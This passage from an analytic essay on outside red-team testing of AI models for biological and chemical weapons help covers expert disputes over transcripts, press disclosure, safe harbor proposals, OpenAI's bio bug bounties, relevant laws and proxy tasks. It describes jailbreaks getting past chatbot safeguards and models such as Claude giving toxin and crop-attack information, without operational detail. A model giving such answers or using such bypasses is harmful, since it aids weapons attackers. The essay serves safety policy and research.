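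Testers and outside experts disputed all of them. Claude had proposed a toxin for use on rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could fairly easily adapt to work on people. The scientist who received the 8,000-word answer accepted that it contained errors, but thought it could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. The Times also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic".

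Much of the disagreement is about who would read the answers. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together, but he worried about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought that practical advice on delivery could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. The developers' reply fits the laboratory results for novices, but it is weaker for trained people because the large laboratory trial did not study them.

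Neither side can settle the matter by experiment, because showing that the instructions work would mean making the weapon. Testers could instead ask the same chatbot, in the same way, about a harmless organism that needs similar techniques, and have a laboratory follow the instructions. If they failed because of errors in the text, the developer's reply would be more convincing. If they worked, "plausible-sounding" would no longer adequately describe what the chatbot produces.

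An independent panel could also read the original conversations. Google relied on its own experts, and the Times chose the seven experts it consulted. If the developer and the testers chose the panel together, its findings would be harder to dismiss, and it could publish a rating without releasing the transcripts.

The reply also limits what a developer can say about publication. If an answer is only plausible text that gives nobody real help, publishing it creates little data hazard, and the developer has no safety reason to object. If the answer is too dangerous to publish, it was too dangerous for the chatbot to give. A developer can consistently say that it doesn't know which is true, and companies write something close to that in their own risk reports. Constantin notes that OpenAI rates GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, which is much less reassuring than its comments on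 individual conversations. The rating and the comments can both be right, since a capable model may give one weak answer.

A tester who says that a transcript would help a terrorist can't consistently post it online. Of the testers in these cases, Relman, Esvelt, FAR.AI and Mindgard all held back what they considered most dangerous.

### What journalists printed and what testers withheld

The newspapers' restraint mostly came from their sources. The Times left out Relman's pathogen at his request, and it never received the conversations that Esvelt thought too dangerous to share. But the Times article included more than a safety report would have needed.

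| Case | Did the coverage name the product? | What readers learned about the answers | What readers learned about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Yes, since its own maker reported the finding | Their number, and that some were known weapons | The general approach |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | Yes | Their length and the kind of weapon | A general description |
| Relman, 2026 | No | The outline of an attack plan | Nothing |
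| Esvelt, 2026 | Yes | Targets, a means of delivery and the type of starting material | How he sometimes presents himself to chatbots |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Yes | The subjects that users asked about | An old trick, which some later accounts spelled out |
| Mindgard, 2026 | Yes | The subjects only | Almost nothing |

The public account of Relman's case outlined the plan vividly enough to show readers what a chatbot could add to an attack. It left out the company name, model version and date, which readers needed to hold anyone to account. Those details would have given an attacker little help in making a weapon. With them, customers would have known which product to question, and other testers could have found out whether the new safeguards worked.

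Naming a product also shows attackers which safeguards to try first, which matters most for an open-weight model. Mindgard took that risk with Kimi, and Garraghan defended the decision by saying the company had warned Moonshot and withheld the key details. People already using Kimi had an interest in knowing, and because Moonshot had stayed silent, Mindgard had little reason to expect the problem to be solved privately.

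A tester's agreement with one newspaper doesn't bind the outlets that rewrite its story. Versions of the Journal's investigation soon appeared in South Korea, Romania and Turkey. Herald Business and Antena 3 both explained the trick for getting around a refusal, and Antena 3 mentioned it in its headline. The trick dates from ChatGPT's early days, so repeating it probably gave away very little. But a recent one would have spread in the same way, and the Journal could not have withdrawn it. A tester should assume that any detail given to a reporter will become public.

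Unlike most testers, journalists are under pressure to publish concrete examples, which make better stories than failure rates. Esvelt and other scientists told the Times that they worried about giving bad actors a road map but hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make safer products. It would be sensible for the expert to say which details are dangerous and for the newspaper to decide everything else, including whether to name the company. Relman's confidentiality agreement prevented that, because the developer had decided before he began that its name would stay confidential.

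### Whether publicity caused the fixes

Companies made changes around the time of several of these reports, but most of the changes came before publication, so the articles themselves can't have caused them.

| Change | When it happened | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Relman's client added safeguards | After his private tests, before the article | Nothing, because the company is unnamed |
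| Google's newest models stopped answering the "more serious" questions | Before or while the Times was reporting | A separate report found the latest Google model worse than rivals at refusing high-risk biological questions |
| Anthropic tightened Claude's filters on an agricultural threat | Before the article | The Times confirmed the refusal, but an older model still answered |
| OpenAI suspended the users' accounts | Before the Journal's article | Nothing beyond the company's account |
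| Moonshot began a review | After Mindgard's post, and apparently after the BBC's questions | No fix announced |

Only Moonshot's response clearly followed publicity. After about two months without replying, the company answered when a broadcaster called. This is good evidence that the press can get a silent company to respond, but not that the company fixed anything.

Google's case suggests that a fix can mislead when a developer blocks the exact questions in an article but not similar ones. Suppose there are 300 kinds of dangerous question and a newspaper describes 12. If the developer blocks only those 12, a reporter who repeats them will get no answers, though the other 96% still work. The separate finding about Google's latest model is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the Times' questions may have been easier to block than the others. To check a fix properly, testers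 need related questions that they have never shown to the developer or the press.

In the agricultural example, Anthropic fixed its newest product but left the information available through an older one. After the company changed its filters, Claude refused the Times' questions about the microbe, but an older version still available to customers described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to an important crop. Sanderford said the company intentionally kept older models available for such questions because they were less likely to give harmful information. That policy is reasonable if the older model has less harmful information to give, but in this case it gave a detailed answer.

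Counting only what happened after publication may understate publicity's effect, because a company can act to avoid a bad article. Developers know that Esvelt talks to journalists and lawmakers, and they may take his private warnings more seriously for that reason. He told the Times that companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it, which is an argument for expert testing more than for press coverage. A tester whose contract forbids any public comment can still warn the developer, but has little leverage if the developer does nothing.

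Published scores may have had more effect than published conversations. According to Hindustan Times, results such as those on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. The scores put pressure on the companies without revealing any test questions or answers to attackers. The evidence that the scores led to the new safeguards is one journalist's judgement, though developers do cite such tests in their own reports.

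Governments can apply much more pressure than newspapers. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to them. Antena 3 reports that officials lifted the restrictions after the company announced that it had removed the ways around its safeguards. The loss of customers gave Anthropic a strong reason to act quickly, and it had to satisfy an authority that could keep the models off the market. None of the newspaper reports affected a company's sales as much. The public still had to trust that the fix worked, because officials had no duty to show how they had checked it.

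### Whether published findings have helped attackers

The reports of the Times, Journal and Kimi cases do not describe anyone using a tester's published finding in a plot. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reporting was not aimed at finding such a link, and an attacker who got an idea from a newspaper would have no reason to mention it.

In the plots and suspicious requests that have come to light, people put their questions to a chatbot themselves and needed no tester's transcript. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat accuse a physician of trying to extract a toxin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he sought was already available online. The newspaper's September 2026 article *Anthropic says it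 blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes how another developer found suspicious use of its own model.

It is harder to tell whether news coverage leads more people to ask AI models about these weapons. Antena 3 reported that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved its abilities in summer 2025. The upgrade may have attracted them, but OpenAI may have become better at noticing such questions, and some users may have wanted to test whether recent warnings about AI and weapons were true. The published accounts don't distinguish between these explanations.

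Developers could measure this attention hazard because they can see what people ask and when. Suppose a company normally flags 30 new accounts a week for questions about weapons, and flags 90 in the week after a major newspaper report. If 55 of the extra 60 users ask only once, most of them were probably curious readers or reporters checking the story. The other five, who return with more detailed questions, would be a better measure of the harm the report did. The company could publish weekly totals without quoting anyone's question.

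Developers would have some reason to exaggerate such a figure because it would support their case against publicity, so an outside reviewer should check how they classified the accounts. The same records could also show whether a developer's own announcements about dangerous capabilities have the same effect as a tester's. If they do, the attention hazard gives everyone a reason to write more plainly about these findings, but it gives developers no special claim to decide what outsiders may publish.

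## Whether biological and chemical testing should be open to anyone

People disagree about who should be free to test whether an AI model can help with biological or chemical weapons, and about whether developers should be allowed to close the accounts of people who try. At present developers mostly decide this themselves, and their rules deter some well-meaning testers as well as the dangerous users they target.

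### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, one of them legal. A developer might sue a tester under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without permission, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking the digital locks on copyrighted work. The developer would promise not to bring either claim against a tester who followed the rules. It would also waive any terms of service that forbade the research, and vouch for the tester's good faith if someone else sued.

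The other promise is a technical one about accounts, because a company that can't sue testers can still block their access. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and would not limit research on the grounds that it might hurt the company. It would let anyone it suspended appeal, and would restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

In return, testers would examine only the systems the developer had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and leave other people's data alone. They would report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. The developer could not be the only judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of the legal promise.

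The protection would extend to any output that a developer's usage policy forbids, including help with weapons. Longpre and colleagues list weapons among the dangers that make outside testing necessary and make no exception for them. A tester who got a chatbot to write racist jokes would have the same duties as one who got it to explain how to make a toxin.

After 90 days, a tester with a dangerous transcript could apparently publish it and keep the protection, as long as publication was lawful. Longpre and colleagues surely did not intend that, since they borrow a definition of good faith from the US Justice Department under which researchers must design their work to avoid harming the public. But careful people can disagree about what is harmful, and with many testers, the most optimistic one would decide whether to publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

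Adding a rule like one the AI company Cohere had in 2024 would close most of the gap. Cohere allowed people to attack its models deliberately, but they had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the result responsibly.

### Judging testers afterwards

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not protect malicious users. Protection would depend on what testers did, as judged afterwards by a court or reviewer, and anyone who had used a model to hurt people would not qualify. Developers would still have to prevent misuse.

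The argument works well for lawsuits. Someone planning a murder is unlikely to worry about being sued for breach of contract, so they would gain almost nothing from a promise not to sue.

Judging afterwards whether a user was a researcher works less well for decisions about closing accounts, because closing one can stop a person halfway through a conversation. If the answer itself does the damage, a later judgement comes too late. FAR.AI's researcher got past Claude's protections in about six hours. If a developer left a suspicious account open for even a day while it investigated, an equally skilled attacker could finish.

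The proposal's appendix deals with this better than the main text. It suggests that testers register before they start, giving their employer, their aims, the sensitive subjects they expect to raise and a timetable. If the developer's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration. If they found none, they could suspend the account. If they found one, they could still suspend it before contacting the tester's institution. The tester could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

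This procedure gives attackers much less cover, but only because it checks people beforehand and lets the developer act first. Several of the same authors accepted this in a shorter version for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, writing that exemptions "may need to be reviewed in advance".

Suspending flagged accounts during a review takes working time from honest testers. Suppose that in one month a developer flags 40 registered testers and two attackers who registered under false pretences. If it suspends all 42 for a 30-day review, the testers lose up to 1,200 days of work between them. If it leaves the accounts open, each attacker has 30 days to do something that may take six hours. Leaving the accounts open is clearly better when the questions are about insults or plagiarism, but suspension is worth the lost work when they are about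 weapons. The developer should then reduce that loss by checking faster. If institutions confirmed their testers within a day, the 40 testers would lose 40 days instead of 1,200.

The best reply on behalf of a safe harbor is probably that closing an account is a weak defence. After Midjourney banned Southen, he opened two more accounts and finished his project, though the company banned those too. An attacker could do the same, or download an open-weight model and need no account. At the moment, a protected account would therefore give an attacker only a little extra help. It would help more if developers got better at recognising returning users, or if their own models became much more capable than open-weight ones.

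Longpre and colleagues admit that their proposal needs "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and that other people may weigh the risk of misuse differently. Three of them were less cautious a few months later, when Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) told Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that "Safety testing does not entail additional safety risks." They reasoned that foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway, and that without outside testing Americans would not know the flaws existed.

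The argument that attackers would find a model's flaws anyway is a good one about hostile governments, which have laboratories and experts of their own. It is weaker for amateurs, who might never have found the flaw, and it overlooks the possibility that a good tester's files will leak. For most kinds of AI failure, the risk added by outside testing is close enough to zero to ignore. One of the few exceptions is when a tester gets a detailed and accurate transcript about a weapon from a model that normally refuses.

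### Four ways to decide who tests

A developer or a government could choose among four broad arrangements for weapons testing.

| Arrangement | Who can test | Who decides | What testers can publish | Who can criticise the developer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbor | Anyone who follows the rules | Each tester, then a reviewer or court if there is a dispute | Anything lawful, after the agreed period | Any tester, without losing an account |
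| Safe harbor that leaves out weapons | Anyone, but only on other subjects | The developer, where weapons are concerned | Anything lawful on other subjects | Any tester, though one who asked about weapons risks a ban |
| Vetted access | People whom an independent body approves | The independent body | Whatever the body's rules allow | Approved testers, if the body protects them |
| Confidential testing | People whom the developer accepts | The developer | Whatever the developer permits | Hardly anyone with first-hand knowledge |

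Some biosecurity advice points towards leaving weapons out of a safe harbor. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn against brainstorming new biological threats. They were not writing about safe harbors, but their warning applies even more strongly to strangers who do so with a chatbot's help. Klyman and colleagues, however, complain that developers forbid researchers to find out whether a chatbot "can be jailbroken" in ways that threaten national security. A safe harbor that excluded weapons would keep that ban in place for the most serious failures.

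An exception would also prevent less than it seems to. Many jailbreaks work on any subject, so a tester who found one while asking about fraud, which the safe harbor would allow, would already have a method that might work for weapons, but couldn't confirm it. The public would learn that a chatbot had helped with fraud, but not whether the same weakness mattered for biology.

The exception becomes more useful if someone else can complete the test. The tester could send the jailbreak to the developer and to an independent laboratory, which would try it on a private set of dangerous questions and tell the tester how serious the result was. Nobody without approval would then need to read a dangerous answer, and the tester could still publish a finding supported by the laboratory's assessment.

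Vetted access would put an independent body between developers and testers. Longpre and colleagues suggest universities, charities or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. The University of Michigan had already played this role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Each approved organisation would have its own access keys, choose its own testers and be responsible for any misuse.

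An organisation that takes the blame for misuse but gets little benefit from good research has a reason to approve almost nobody. Developers could also choose only friendly organisations, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest checking whether the tester belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, which would count against an independent artist such as Southen. A vetting body could avoid some of these problems by approving requests by default, as the DNA-screening committee does.

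The vetting body would also need funding from someone who does not control it. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators and assign auditors to audits. If developers could not choose their auditors, auditors would have less reason to fear losing work for being harsh.

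### Payment and silence

OpenAI runs bug bounties that pay people to attack its biological safeguards, on condition that they keep the results confidential. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that could get answers to all ten of the company's biological and chemical questions in a fresh conversation. A team that needed several jailbreaks to get all ten answers could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that autumn, but the winning jailbreak also had to avoid triggering the company's moderation.

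By April 2026, the test had shrunk to five questions, all about biology, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can apply, but OpenAI chooses whom to accept, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

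This arrangement deals with the information hazard better than the others. OpenAI writes the questions, so testers don't have to invent dangerous ones. Attackers learn nothing from a tester who keeps the agreement, and the company can start work on a fix at once. The payment also gives a skilled person a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling or posting it.

The bounty's target leaves out some dangerous jailbreaks, though. Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, and that its successes are independent. It would get through ten questions in one attempt only about 11% of the time, and five questions about 33% of the time. But an attacker stuck at one point needs only one answer, which the jailbreak would provide 80% of the time. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success at its discretion. The 2026 terms also mention only biology, so a method that worked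 only for chemical weapons might not count.

The greater drawback is that the agreement keeps testers from disclosing what they found. If a tester found a jailbreak and OpenAI took six months to fix it, customers would not know unless the company told them. Even a tester who believed the public was in danger would have to break the agreement to say so. A similar agreement kept Relman from naming the company that hired him.

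A developer could keep the prompts and answers secret but still publish how many people took part in each round, how many succeeded and how long each fix took. It could also let testers say, after a fixed period, that they had reported a serious weakness and whether the developer had fixed it. METR had a similar right to disclose redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's work on AI research.

A developer is free to run a bounty alongside vetted access, and the combination would suit weapons testing better than either alone. The bounty would attract people who are good at breaking things, and the vetted testers could publish their findings. Developers have had little reason to add vetted access. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The researchers asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor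 for social media research to cover generative AI, and to expand a Defense Department bounty to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour in AI models as well as security flaws.

### Laws that a developer cannot waive

A developer can waive only its own right to sue testers. Longpre and colleagues say that their proposal would protect testers from civil claims but not from prosecution, and that in some places merely asking a model for certain material can be a crime.

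The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind governments, which enforce them on individuals through national law. Both allow work on protection against such weapons. Asking a chatbot a question is unlikely to breach either treaty, because they mainly concern the weapons themselves. But a tester who made a toxin to check the chatbot's instructions could be in serious legal trouble.

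American federal law forbids people to spread information about making a weapon of mass destruction if they intend someone to use it in a violent crime, or know that the recipient means to. A tester who publishes a transcript as a warning has no such intention, so American law mostly leaves the decision to publish to the tester. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses, so a hobbyist who saves a chatbot's answers may be at greater legal risk than a professor who saves the same answers, whatever the developer has promised them.

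Export controls can apply even to careful testers. American rules restrict the transfer of some technical information about making controlled items, and sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The rules generally don't apply to information that is already published. An American tester might need a licence to email a detailed transcript to a Chinese developer, even to help it fix its model. Reporting the weakness without the model's answers would usually avoid the need for a licence, and normally gives the developer enough to reproduce the weakness.

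The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. This policy helps testers who bypass a chatbot's restrictions, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't cover weapons laws. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give clear guidance on testing for illegal content and to write protections into law where necessary. For biology and chemistry, a government could protect testers approved by an independent body, who would then know in advance which questions were lawful.

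### The American copyright exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Academic researchers, the bounty company HackerOne and a trade group called the Hacking Policy Council supported a broader version covering discrimination, infringement and other harmful outputs. Klyman and colleagues note that a section of the Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner also endorsed an exemption.

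The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing a proposed exemption for AI security research (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024), and the Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Officials called the research valuable, but Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said, "It simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

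The office gave two main reasons. The law probably doesn't forbid what the researchers were doing. It applies to measures that a person can normally pass only with the owner's key or an equivalent, such as a password. A chatbot's safeguards don't work that way, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through them, and a jailbreak is just another prompt. Opening a new account after a ban doesn't bypass that kind of measure either, though it may break the terms of service.

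The other reason was that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. One team had to limit its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got the team's account suspended. The suspension did not involve copyright law, so an exemption would not have reopened the account.

This reasoning helps testers in one way: an official body has said that jailbreak prompts alone are unlikely to break this law, which should discourage people from threatening testers with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning. However, the opinion rests on the evidence in one proceeding, and a court could disagree. Another part of the government, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, already disagreed. It supported an exemption and argued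 that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions would count as breaking a lock.

The head of the Copyright Office also had doubts about letting testers into other people's computers. Earlier exemptions mostly concerned things people had lawfully acquired, such as their own phones, while a chatbot runs on the developer's servers. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies that offer free services. Her concerns were general, but they apply more strongly to testing for weapons capabilities than to testing for bias.

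Supporters can try again in the next round. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that in April GitHub, a platform for sharing code, was asking developers which issues to raise. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), officials had sorted the new petitions into ten groups by late October, the first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and exemptions will run for three years from October 2027. Even a successful petition would protect testers from only one law. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still worry researchers, and a developer could still close their accounts.

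### What harmless tasks can and cannot show

Testers can avoid many of these difficulties by using proxy tasks, such as asking a chatbot how to grow harmless bacteria. Asking this breaks no weapons law and creates no dangerous transcript, and the tester can check the answer in a laboratory. The tester can publish the whole test, and anyone can repeat it. Developers have little reason to close an account over such questions, so this kind of testing could be open to everyone without a special promise from developers.

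A proxy test shows what a model can do, but not which requests it will refuse. A chatbot that explains a harmless procedure may refuse to explain the dangerous version, and a test made up entirely of harmless questions would miss a failure in the safeguards. A proxy can also overstate the danger if the developer removed material on dangerous organisms from the model's training data, because the model might then answer questions about yeast well but questions about a dangerous virus poorly.

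Proxies can also understate the danger, because some parts of an attack have no harmless equivalent. For example, Gupta and colleagues saw help with avoiding detection in their chemical plans, and a test that asks volunteers to grow bacteria can't measure that. To pick a good substitute, the tester also has to know which skills the dangerous task requires, and an attacker would want a full account of those skills.

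Testers can avoid part of the problem by combining two kinds of question. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 harmless laboratory questions and it answers 80 correctly. The tester then uses a jailbreak to ask 100 dangerous questions, stops each reply at the first line and records only whether the model began to answer. If it began to answer 20, a reasonable first estimate is that it would have answered about 16 of them (80%) correctly. Nobody has to read a complete dangerous answer to make this estimate.

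The estimate assumes that the model is as accurate on dangerous subjects as on harmless ones. If its accuracy on dangerous subjects were only 30%, the true figure would be six. A few vetted testers could check the assumption by reading complete answers to a small sample of the dangerous questions. They could then publish the model's accuracy on both kinds of subject, so that everyone else could interpret their own results without seeing the answers.
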